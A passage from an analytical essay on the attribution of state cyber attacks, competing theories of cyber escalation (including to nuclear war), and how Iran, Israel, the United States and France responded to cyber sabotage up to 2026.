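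Governments reached private conclusions sooner than these dates suggest, and they sometimes go public quickly. On February 15, 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers flooded Ukrainian banks and government websites with traffic. The White House blamed the GRU three days later, citing traffic from known GRU infrastructure. American intelligence was watching Russia closely at the time, the government wanted to expose Russia's actions, and the attack was simple and immediately visible.

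Hidden sabotage is harder to attribute. A government that found years-old code during a confrontation would have to judge within days who had planted it and whether it was part of the current dispute. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than the investigation. Under that pressure, officials would probably suspect the enemy they were already facing. They would often be right, but a third country that wanted to provoke a war could exploit that assumption.

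### Knowing and proving it in public

A government may be sure who carried out an attack but have good reasons to withhold its evidence. If the evidence came from an informant or a tapped line, the government would lose that source by revealing it. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the attack on Saudi Aramco in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly connecting the two. Journalists understood that he was hinting at Iranian responsibility, but nobody could check the claim.

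The American sanctions of August 24, 2026 were much more specific. The Treasury Department's press release announcing them, *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, names five Iranian men. It accuses three of them of stealing data from American energy companies, defence contractors and other organisations since late 2023, as part of a group that often worked for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. It does not explain how the department knows this.

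The Treasury did not have to explain its allegation, because American sanctions require only a "reason to believe" it and can rest on secret evidence. Criminal charges require probable cause, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Six days before the sanctions, prosecutors had unsealed charges against 17 Iranians, including four of the five men. The Justice Department's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) describes the charges as "merely accusations". An American court is unlikely to test them at trial unless the defendants leave Iran.

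The two departments also describe the men's clients differently. Prosecutors place the men in the Mabna Institute and say the company carried out many of its intrusions for the Revolutionary Guards, a different branch of the Iranian state. Both accounts could be true, because the company had several clients. The Treasury Department adds that some members put their own profits first and that two of them stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company in 2025. Proving that one of these men broke into an American utility would therefore not prove that Tehran ordered it.

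The sanctions were for theft, although the United States was also dealing with ongoing sabotage. Route Fifty's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical infrastructure breaches* (2026) reported that some officials suspected Iran-linked hackers of the attacks on water utilities in at least 12 states, but that CISA had not publicly attributed them. A warning from the FBI and the NSA the previous week did not name the hackers either, according to The Record's *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*. The agencies may have been unsure who was responsible, or they may have known and chosen not to say, and outsiders, including Iran, could not tell which.

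Rid and Buchanan think governments should publish more, because detail makes an accusation more credible and lets other experts correct or extend it. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, for example, the FBI blamed North Korea within a month, but Edwards and colleagues note that experts remained sceptical until more evidence came out. But hackers also read published reports and learn which mistakes to avoid.

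### How far the problem is solved

Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, writes that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, somebody has identified the source of much of the significant activity. Rid and Buchanan write that an investigator needs to find only one of an attacker's mistakes, and they expect the best-equipped states to benefit most. When a country like the United States has months to investigate and the culprit is a major state, the problem of identifying the responsible country now seems mostly solved.

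Identifying the exact organisation is less certain, and investigators have disagreed over which Russian group attacked Poland's energy sector. Poland could protest to Moscow without resolving this, but the answer would matter a great deal if it wanted to retaliate against the unit responsible or know whether the Russian leadership had approved the attack.

Proxies make it even harder to judge whether a state ordered an attack. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that Shia activists inside the kingdom had attacked Aramco. Because Iran is a Shia power, the investigators might assume that it had given the order, even if they had evidence only against the activists. A state with weaker intelligence services than its attacker would be especially prone to this error, and that describes most states that the United States or China might sabotage.

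Sabotage that looks like an accident may never be investigated. Staff at both the Saudi petrochemical plant and the smaller Polish heat plant at first attributed the trouble to innocent causes. Antiy makes a similar point about fast16. If a structure failed years after somebody tampered with its design calculations, engineers would first suspect the designer, the materials or the builders. By the time anybody thought of malware, the infected computers would probably be gone.

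## Theories of how a cyber operation could lead to war

A government that identifies an intruder within hours still has to guess what the intruder is planning. Some scholars think a wrong guess could start a war, while others think cyber operations are too slow and weak to start one. They disagree less than they seem to, because some are writing about peacetime and others about a nuclear crisis.

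### Breaking in for defence

A security dilemma arises when a state arms to protect itself and thereby frightens a neighbour into arming too, although neither wants a war. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Ben Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applied it to hacking. The argument, which Lawfare summarises in a review, has three steps:

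1. A state that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's networks in a war has to break into them beforehand.
2. A state that only wants to protect itself also benefits from breaking in.
3. States that discover an intruder therefore feel threatened, whatever the intruder's purpose.

Even a purely defensive state may have reason to break into foreign networks. Buchanan gave an example in an interview with Sebenius (2017). In the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers to learn who they were and how they operated, then used this knowledge to improve its own defences. Chinese officials who found the Americans in their systems would have had little reason to believe the intrusion was defensive.

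If Buchanan is right, two states that mean each other no harm will still break into each other's networks, and each intrusion they discover will make them more hostile. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, which he wrote with Fiona Cunningham, explains how discovering an intrusion during a crisis could lead a state to use force. Leaders may fear that they will lose a weapon they need if they wait. They already distrust the rival, so they see the intrusion as one more hostile act. The surprise may make them angry, and angry people tend to take more risks than frightened ones. Leaders may also decide without consulting the specialists who know that such intrusions are routine. The intruder can't easily reassure them by promising only to spy, because the same access could be used for an attack.

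Buchanan and Cunningham also write that leaders might hold back because they expect the attack to do little damage, or because they take it seriously but do not want a war over the dispute. A victim is more likely to escalate deliberately if it is the stronger side, faces only one hostile state in cyberspace and cares a great deal about the outcome.

Some of the evidence Buchanan and Cunningham looked for is ambiguous. They concede that officials who never discuss the danger may have overlooked it or may rightly think it small. Better evidence against the security dilemma would be records of leaders who repeatedly found a distrusted rival in vital networks during crises and treated the intrusion as ordinary spying. American restraint over Volt Typhoon is not such a case, because the United States and China were not in a military confrontation when the campaign became public.

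### The same code in peacetime and in a crisis

Suppose a government finds malware in the network that runs its air defences. If it acts first, perhaps by striking the rival's hacking unit, it would lose 20 arbitrary units, including the damage from the conflict that would probably follow. If it waits and the rival attacks, it would lose 100.

Suppose a government would lose 100 units if it were attacked and 20 if it acted first. If the chance of an attack is p, its expected loss from waiting is 100 × p, so it acts first if it thinks an attack is more than 20 percent likely.

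- In peacetime it puts the chance at 5 percent. Waiting costs 100 × 0.05 = 5, so it waits.
- In a crisis it puts the chance at 40 percent. Waiting costs 100 × 0.40 = 40, so it acts.

The malware is identical in both cases, and the government learns nothing from it about the rival's plans. This is an extreme version of Buchanan's point that spying and preparing for an attack look alike. If such code were instead twice as likely to turn up when the rival is about to attack as when it is not, the estimates would rise from 5 to about 10 percent and from 40 to about 57 percent, and the decisions would stay the same. The peacetime estimate would pass 20 percent only if the code were nearly five times as likely to turn up before an attack as at other times.

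Other assumptions matter more. If acting first prevented only half of the attacks, the threshold would rise to 40 percent, and the government in the crisis would have no reason to prefer it. The government could also clean its network. If this cost 5 and stopped three quarters of attacks, the expected cost in the crisis would be 5 + 10 = 15, which is better than acting first. But cleaning takes time, and if the government could stop only half of the attacks before the rival was ready, the expected cost would be 5 + 20 = 25 and acting first would again be better. Removing an intruder quickly may therefore do more to prevent escalation than identifying who it is.

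The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* lists several influences on such a decision, including how much leaders trust the intruding country and how critical the network is. In the example, trust affects the probability of an attack, and the importance of the network affects the figure of 100. The gap between 20 and 100 also matters. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, accidents are more likely to lead to escalation when states fear underreacting more than overreacting.

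### Nuclear systems that also serve conventional forces

For a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network, the loss from an attack could be far greater than 100. James Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives four reasons why a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia could turn nuclear by mistake:

- Conventional weapons and hacking increasingly threaten the satellites, radars and communication links that control nuclear forces.
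- The United States, and probably China and Russia too, increasingly rely on equipment that also serves conventional forces.
- Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer backups.
- All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on such equipment.

An attack meant only to win a conventional battle could still raise the risk of nuclear war. For example, one side might blind an early-warning satellite so that its conventional missiles get through. If the satellite also watches for nuclear missiles, the other side has to consider that a nuclear strike may be coming. Acton (2018) calls this "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state fears that it will soon be unable to limit the damage of a later nuclear war and so feels pressure to act while it still can. China or Russia might also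 fear losing their nuclear weapons altogether unless they used them.

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) argues that hacking adds three ways for a conflict to escalate by mistake. The victim may take spying for an attack. Malware meant for conventional forces may spread to nuclear systems, which is a real possibility because every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The victim may also blame the enemy it is already facing for an operation by a third country's hackers.

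In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, then a White House official, the government "assumed" that Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers, some of them American. The case supports Acton's claim about misattribution, but the mistake did not start a war, and the networks handled logistics and communications, not nuclear weapons.

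A state might even raise the alarm when nobody has hacked it. A skilled attack on a command system could stay hidden until launch, so a government that believes its enemy is skilled can suspect an attack without any sign of one. If an old component fails in a crisis, its operators may prefer to blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be in trouble.

Acton thinks a permanent "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear forces is fanciful, because governments have several communication systems and could find ways to launch without electronics. He thinks an attacker could hope for a "pause button" at most. But his argument depends only on what the victim fears, and the evidence about those fears is uneven. He cites two Chinese scholars who report acute concern among Chinese analysts. Russian experts disagree. Three, including a former officer of the missile forces, thought Russia's command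 systems were probably safe from hackers because they were isolated. Another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to nuclear forces.

Acton's theory would look weaker if nuclear-armed states fought a conventional war, damaged each other's warning or communication systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and made no nuclear preparations in response. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 without causing nuclear escalation. This is a weak test because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have mistaken the strike for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack.

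### A secret advantage in a nuclear crisis

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, worry about the opposite case, in which the victim finds nothing. They contrast nuclear weapons with hacking. A state can display its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, because even one that gets through can destroy a city. The Soviet Union, for example, drove its missiles through Red Square for foreign officers to see. Each side therefore knew roughly how much damage a war would do and had good reason to compromise.

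A state that reveals a hack usually loses the access it gained, because the victim can repair the flaw. A state that has hacked an enemy's weapons and disabled them therefore can't use that advantage to frighten the enemy into backing down. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

Suppose a small nuclear power has twelve missiles and expects most of them to work, but a larger rival has secretly used a cyber operation to make nearly all of them fail if launched. When the two quarrel over an island, neither backs down, because the small state trusts its missiles and the large one knows that few would work. Revealing the sabotage might persuade the small state to back down, but it would also allow that state to fix its missiles, so the large state says nothing. Both then take risks that they would avoid if they knew the same facts.

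Gartzke and Lindsay analyse six situations, which differ in whether the hack is real, whether the victim detects anything and whether the victim can fix it. Some are false alarms, in which the victim believes it has detected a hack that didn't happen.

| | No hack | Real hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Victim detects a hack but can't fix it | The rival can bluff, or the victim may use its weapons early | The hacker can demand concessions, or the victim may use its weapons early |
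| Victim detects a hack and fixes it | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Most other writers fear that a victim that discovers a cyber operation against its weapons may launch them before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that risk, but they point out that discovering its own weakness can also make a government more cautious and willing to compromise.

States have wanted this kind of advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay cite documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained about CANOPY WING, an American Cold War programme that apparently included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. They consider a crisis most dangerous between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is better at hacking and the weak one is worse at noticing it. They also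 worry about the United States and China. A crisis between equally capable states is safer, in their view, because neither can count on hacking the other unnoticed.

This theory is weakest in assuming that the hacker can be confident the attack will work. If Acton is right that an attacker could only pause an enemy's nuclear forces, the large state in the example could not be sure that the missiles would fail. One working missile could destroy a city, so the state should be almost as cautious as before. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, also stresses how difficult it is to get into such systems remotely. Gartzke and Lindsay think that hacking only slightly raises a tiny risk of nuclear war, but they consider that risk worth worrying about because the consequences would be so terrible.

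Gartzke and Lindsay's theory is also the hardest of these to test, because a successful secret hack leaves no public trace. It would count against the theory if archives eventually showed that a government with secret access to an enemy's nuclear systems was no bolder in a crisis than it had been without that access. The theory would also be much weaker if hackers learned to demonstrate their access without losing it. This may sometimes be possible, since Gartzke and Lindsay note that some hidden implants could be hard to remove in time, and that the United States found ways to let the Soviet Union know it could sink Soviet submarines without revealing the crucial details.

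### Slow, limited and costly to use

Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, ask why, if hacking is so dangerous, no exchange of cyber attacks between states had grown into a serious conflict. (Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan.) They give four reasons:

- A state that wants to hit back may not have access to a suitable target at that moment.
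- If it does, the effects are uncertain and usually small.
- An attack may expose the hackers' tools and cost the state a valuable source of intelligence.
- Leaders have little reason to answer with military force, because cyber attacks hardly ever injure anybody.

Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months", whereas an air force can store a guided bomb for years. Hackers therefore have to stop and rebuild their access during a conflict, which gives diplomats time to talk. The victim also needs time to work out who was responsible.

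To support their argument that cyber attacks do limited damage, Borghard and Lonergan use Hurricane Sandy as a comparison. In 2012 the storm cut off power to more than 8.5 million people on the American east coast, in some places for weeks. The US National Hurricane Center attributed about 50 deaths to the long outages. A cyber attack that caused an equally large blackout might kill a similar number, far fewer than even a limited bombing campaign could. The comparison is fair for blackouts but not for attacks like Triton, which targeted safety systems.

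Borghard and Lonergan's argument about timing has a gap, because states can break into networks years before a crisis. They reply that defenders will find some of this access, and that attackers will struggle to keep the rest once an exchange of cyber attacks begins. This is a good reason to expect a long exchange to die down, but a single prepared attack might be enough to start a war. Preparation can also be quick, as it was at the smaller Polish heat plant.

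The theory implies that cyber exchanges between states will stay limited and rarely lead to bombing. Several rounds of increasingly damaging attacks within a few days would be evidence against it, as would one state bombing another over a cyber attack alone. But Borghard and Lonergan allow that if the stakes are very high, a government that wants to escalate but has no suitable cyber attack ready may use military force instead. Their *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023) adds that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation where conventional and nuclear forces depend on each other. On that point they largely agree with Acton.

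Beckerman (2022) argues in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* that there is no such dilemma. In an ordinary arms race, a state can count its rival's tanks and buy more of its own. A cyber attack does not reveal everything the rival can do or intends to do, so the victim has nothing specific to match. Beckerman cites the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, which did not lead to open war between Saudi Arabia and Iran despite their bitter rivalry.

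This is a good argument against the idea that a cyber arms race leads to war by itself. It is less convincing against Buchanan and Cunningham, who are concerned with an intruder in a military network during a crisis, when leaders who do not know their rival's abilities could assume the worst. Beckerman allows one exception, for attacks that threaten a foreign leader's political survival. These may be far more provocative than their physical effects suggest, and they get little attention in the other theories.

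### Hacking instead of bombing

Some scholars argue that cyber operations can even prevent war. In their view, leaders often feel they have to respond to a provocation but fear the consequences of a military strike. A cyber operation lets them respond in a way the other side can tolerate, because nobody dies. If these scholars are right, leaders who have a cyber option should be less likely to use force than leaders in similar crises who do not.

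*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, calls this effect "pressure release" and gives an example from June 2019. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He let a cyber operation against Iranian computers go ahead, and Iran did not respond violently.

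This case fits the theory that cyber operations substitute for force, but Trump had already cancelled the strikes for fear of casualties. The alternative to the operation may have been to do nothing, in which case the operation added a small provocation to the crisis. Stuxnet is the other common example, but at most it helped to postpone the bombing of Natanz. The best evidence against substitution would be records showing that leaders who approved cyber operations had usually already ruled out force.

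Aanonsen raises a different objection, that scholars drew much of their belief in cyber operations as a substitute for force from Stuxnet, and that this belief then influenced policy. Governments may therefore choose hacking partly because experts have described it as safer, so their choice is poor evidence that it is safe. Healey and Jervis also warn that leaders convinced that cyber operations are harmless will become careless with them. Writing about American policy under Trump, the Cato Institute argued that cyber operations had not yet caused escalation but that a more aggressive approach could change this.

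### Where the theories conflict

Theorists disagree most directly about how leaders behave when their cyber weapons may soon stop working. Borghard and Lonergan think leaders hold back, because an attack uses up access that took years to gain and that they may need more urgently later. Healey and Jervis argue instead that in an acute crisis, when war seems likely and the enemy may find the malware any day, a government has a strong reason to use it at once. They compare this pressure to that of the mobilisation timetables of 1914. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how likely leaders think war is. Records from the first days of a major crisis could settle the matter by showing whether governments used their best access or saved it.

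They also disagree about how uncertainty affects leaders. Lonergan writes for the Atlantic Council that ambiguity and deniability give both sides room to back down, while Buchanan and Acton argue that uncertainty encourages leaders to assume the worst. In the worked example, leaders who behaved as Lonergan expects would keep their estimate of the chance of an attack low until they knew more, and leaders who behaved as Buchanan expects would raise it. Leaders probably vary in how they react, and the same leader may react differently to a hacked bank than to a hacked missile base.

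Acton's theory and Gartzke and Lindsay's theory have conflicting implications for defence. If the main danger is a hack that nobody notices, as Gartzke and Lindsay argue, nuclear-armed states should search their command networks as thoroughly as possible. But such searches will also turn up more spies, old malware and false alarms, the discoveries Acton fears in a crisis. Searching hard in peacetime would reduce both dangers, because governments would have time to investigate and remove what they found.

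Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the theories address different situations. Borghard and Lonergan mostly explain why states that trade cyber attacks do not go to war. Acton starts with a conventional war between nuclear powers, and Gartzke and Lindsay start with a nuclear standoff. Healey and Jervis combine the two sides, expecting hacking to release pressure in calm periods and add to it in acute crises. The worked example gives the same result with no change in technology.

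The long record of restraint in peacetime therefore supports Borghard and Lonergan but is weak evidence against the others. The pessimists can always reply that a crisis was not serious enough to test their theories, so they should say in advance which crises would count. By Buchanan and Cunningham's standards, a military confrontation between the United States and China in which one side found the other in its command networks would clearly count. In 2020 they knew of no military crisis between the two countries since both had developed offensive cyber capabilities. The wargame study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* notes that research on hacking and nuclear weapons can't yet establish which routes to nuclear use are more likely than others.

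## What states did after being attacked

No government is publicly known to have started a war over a cyber attack. The nearest case came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. Several researchers have tried to measure this restraint by counting incidents, and their counts suggest that ordinary hacking carries little risk of escalation. However, the long conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States did go from sabotage to open war, though the sabotage may have had little to do with that.

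### Three attempts to count

In 2014, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness published the first large count of cyber incidents between rival states. They found 110 incidents among 126 pairs of rivals between 2001 and 2011. The count included only attacks by a government, or by hackers working for one, on the rival's government or on a private target important to its security. Valeriano and Maness rated severity from 1, for nuisances such as a disabled website, to 5, for a catastrophe. Only 20 of the pairs had any incidents, and most incidents were mild, so they concluded that states were holding back.

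Two years later, they compared the incidents with weekly records of relations between the governments. Most incidents made no measurable difference to those relations. The main exception was denial of service, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. These attacks do little damage, but they are highly visible, and a government may feel it has to react to an attack its citizens have noticed.

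The dataset leaves out anything that stayed secret, including retaliation. If Iran hacked an American company in revenge and nobody noticed, the original attack would appear in the dataset as one Iran had not responded to.

Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) asked whether hacking affects the fighting in a war already under way. They collected data on about 1,800 cyber attacks and 26,000 acts of physical violence from the war in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. They sorted the cyber attacks into propaganda and disruption, then tested whether a rise in one kind of event predicted a rise in another over the following days. Violence by one side predicted violence by the other, but cyber attacks predicted neither more fighting nor less, and the hackers barely reacted to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result. However, most of the cyber attacks were crude,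 and the two categories leave out spying, which may be the most useful thing hackers do in a war.

In *Cyber Escalation*, Schulze, Kerscher and Bochtler (2020) studied the United States and Iran for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a Berlin think tank. They gathered 44 cyber events and 24 conventional ones, such as missile attacks, from press reports between early 2019 and July 2020. They placed each event on a six-step ladder, where spying counted as 2 ("minor harassment") and a successful attack on critical infrastructure as 5.

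| | Cyber attacks | Average step, cyber | Average step, conventional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | 34 | 2 | 3.5 |
| United States | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

Both countries tended to answer conventional attacks with conventional attacks, usually of similar intensity. One side answered a conventional attack with a milder cyber attack in only two cases. This is little evidence that hacking lets leaders step back from force, although Schulze and colleagues think the American cases suggest it does.

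The averages are less informative than they look. Four American operations are too few for a meaningful average, and Iran's is low partly because much of its hacking was spying, which scored 2 by definition. Schulze and colleagues also dated each event by its first press report, so they often couldn't tell whether one attack was a response to another. They acknowledge that outsiders see far less of American hacking than of Iranian hacking.

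### Iran's answer to Stuxnet

Iran did not retaliate with force after Stuxnet came to light in 2010. Schulze and colleagues write that Iran began building its own ability to attack foreign networks, citing a December 2011 press report about a $1 billion programme. In April 2012 malware wiped computers in Iran's oil industry. Four months later Iranian hackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, and in September they began a sustained campaign to flood the websites of American banks with traffic.

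An internal NSA memo from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later, is unusually direct evidence of Iran's motive for the bank attacks. NSA analysts wrote that intercepted communications showed the attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. They added that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. But the choice of banks as targets fits retaliation for sanctions at least as well. In 2012 the United States and Europe were cutting Iran off from international banking and from its oil customers, so Iranian leaders may have been responding to both the sanctions and the action against the nuclear programme.

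The Obama administration did not retaliate in any way that became public. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that officials had decided against breaking into the attackers' network in Iran and had instead asked 120 countries to help block the attack traffic. In March 2016, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 financial institutions.

Iran retaliated about two years after Stuxnet became public, against companies that had nothing to do with the malware. A study that covered only the first days or weeks would have found no retaliation.

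### A drone, a water system and a port

After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump let a cyber operation go ahead that reportedly disabled Iranian missile launchers. *Control, Alt, Influence*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the launchers' computers as probably accessible only in person or through suppliers, so the United States had probably gained access long before it lost the drone.

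Schulze and colleagues treat the operation as a deliberate signal on the grounds that Washington announced it beforehand, but the news report they cite appeared after it. If nobody warned Iran, the operation looks more like ordinary covert action that leaked, and is weaker evidence that the two governments were carefully signalling restraint to each other.

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad, and Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. Many security experts expected a destructive cyber attack in revenge. Schulze and colleagues found none and note that such attacks take preparation.

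The clearest tit-for-tat exchange began in late April 2020, when hackers whom officials linked to Iran got into the control systems of Israeli water facilities. Israel stopped them before they did serious harm, though press reports suggested that hundreds of people could have fallen ill. About two weeks later, a cyber attack disrupted the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, and officials told The Washington Post that Israel was behind it. Schulze and colleagues placed both attacks on step 5, even though they reserve that step for successful attacks and Israel had stopped the first one.

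Israel responded quickly with a similar attack that, as far as anyone knows, killed no one. The hacking continued that summer with smaller attacks on Israeli water pumps. Neither government escalated to bombing in response to these attacks.

### Explosions at Natanz

On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Some observers feared another cyber attack like Stuxnet, but press reports soon pointed to a planted bomb. On April 11, 2021, the plant lost power. Israeli media first reported a cyber attack, but later reports described explosives. Iran blamed Israel. Neither case is good evidence about hacking, but the second shows how Iran reacted to damage it couldn't hide or blame on faulty parts.

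Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and not far from the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. President Hassan Rouhani presented this as a response to the sabotage. Iran also wanted something to trade in negotiations over a return to the 2015 nuclear agreement. By May 2025 it had about 400 kilograms of uranium at this level, according to the IAEA. When Israel attacked Iran the following month, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited Iran's highly enriched uranium as a reason.

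### What hackers did for the bombers

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with strikes on Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. According to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, American hackers disrupted a military system connected to the three sites, which helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the American aircraft. The Middle East Institute describes how Iran's hackers broke into surveillance systems and spread AI-generated disinformation alongside missile attacks. Iran responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, which fits the earlier pattern of responding to force with force.

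The war that began on February 28, 2026 opened in much the same way, but on a larger scale. Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports that General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, counted US Cyber Command among the "first movers" and said it had helped disrupt Iranian communications and sensors.

Hackers also helped to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that morning. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises what sources told the Financial Times. Israel was watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, and one showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park. Together with access to mobile phone networks, this let Israel confirm that Khamenei's meeting with senior officials was going ahead. Another operation blocked phones near his compound so that his guards could not be warned. Kostyuk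 and Zhukov's two categories could not capture this kind of spying, which plainly affected events on the ground.

About four hours into the attack, most of Iran lost its internet connection. Uren attributes this to the Iranian government, while *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it is unclear who was responsible. Uren suggests that hacking may have a natural limit in wartime, because the better it works, the more reason the victim has to disconnect. Bombing also disrupts the daily routines that spies have spent years learning.

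RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* leaves open whether hacking does more than help with a first strike, and notes Caine's claim that the hacking continued through the first 57 hours. Outsiders can't check that claim, but the evidence for the opening hours is better, partly because the United States had used hackers in a similar way in 2025 and again in January 2026, when hackers cut power during the raid that captured Venezuela's president. In all three cases the hacking made a military operation safer for the attacker, whereas Stuxnet was supposed to do the damage on its own.

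Iran's hackers started slowly. They wiped tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, but in April Fortune (2026) still described pro-Iranian attacks as high in volume and low in impact. CSIS suggested that air strikes and the internet blackout had disrupted the hackers' work, and that missiles were quicker to use than carefully prepared malware. In the first days of the war, Iran used drones to damage three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

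### How Western governments answered Iran

The attacks became more damaging in the summer. Iran is the main suspect in July's attacks on American water systems and a British power plant. Reuters' *US eyes Iran as possible culprit in dozens of new cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in November American investigators suspected Iran of hacking as many as 50 ships carrying oil, gas and chemicals, although they also considered Russia. In early March, CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* predicted that the bombing would probably begin a new phase of cyber escalation rather than end one. That prediction now looks right, although nobody has shown that the hacking changed the course of the war.

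*French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) describes one of the most disruptive attacks, in which hackers turned up the temperature of some French supermarket refrigerators on October 11 so far that they caught fire. One supermarket owner thought the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros. A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and forced French blood banks to move some of their stock. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the security firm Recorded Future had not independently tied the Iranian group it was tracking to these attacks.

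On November 9, French officials blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Paris prosecutor's office also concluded that the attackers had been serving Iran (CBS News, *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*), and France requested international arrest warrants (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). The next day, the foreign ministry summoned the Iranian ambassador. The foreign minister promised to seek European sanctions and warned of further measures that France might not discuss publicly (Irish, 2026, *France summons Iran envoy over supermarket fridge hack, warns of response*). Datasets built from press reports will not include any hack that France has since carried out against Iran in return.

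The United States has mostly answered with warnings, sanctions and criminal charges. In November 2023, hackers broke into controllers at American water facilities and made the screens display an anti-Israel message, according to CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The Treasury responded three months later by sanctioning six Revolutionary Guards officials. The public response in 2026 has been similar, and often vague about who carried out which attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief* reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, accused Iran of attacking American infrastructure since the start of the war but did not link Iran to the latest outages. Because the two countries were already at war, outsiders can't tell whether any American air strike was partly a response to hacking.

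| Attack | Known or reported answer | Time to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet, public from June 2010 | Sustained attacks on American banks | About 2 years |
| American banks, September 2012 | Criminal charges | 3½ years |
| Israeli water, April 2020 | Cyber attack on an Iranian port | About 2 weeks |
| Natanz power supply, April 2021 (explosion) | Enrichment to 60 percent | 2 days |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Accusation, ambassador summoned, sanctions sought | About 4 weeks |

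None of these responses was military. The fastest, a change Iran made to its own nuclear programme, also had the most serious consequences. It required no investigation or access to anyone's network.

American officials do not expect a preliminary agreement with Iran to stop Iranian hacking. In June 2026, after Washington and Tehran reached the agreement, Nextgov/FCW interviewed five current and two former officials for *US officials see Iran cyber threat persisting despite preliminary deal* (2026). One said that cyber activity might slow down but "definitely won't stop". The agreement apparently did not mention hacking, and one former official pointed out that Tehran does not fully control the groups that sympathise with it. A year earlier, AP's *Iranian cyberattacks remain a threat despite ceasefire, US officials warn* (2025) reported a similar warning from the FBI and other agencies.

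The attacks on water systems began about six weeks after the agreement, so the officials were right that it would not stop the hacking. It is unclear whether hacking would outlast a real peace, because news reports in November and December still described the war as under way. In August, Iran threatened cyber attacks if the American bombing resumed (Combs 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). Schulze and colleagues describe such attacks as part of Iran's system of deterrence, alongside its missiles, allied militias and ability to disrupt shipping. That system may have deterred earlier attacks, but it did not prevent the strikes of 2025 or 2026.

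### Did sabotage delay the war, cause it or hardly matter?

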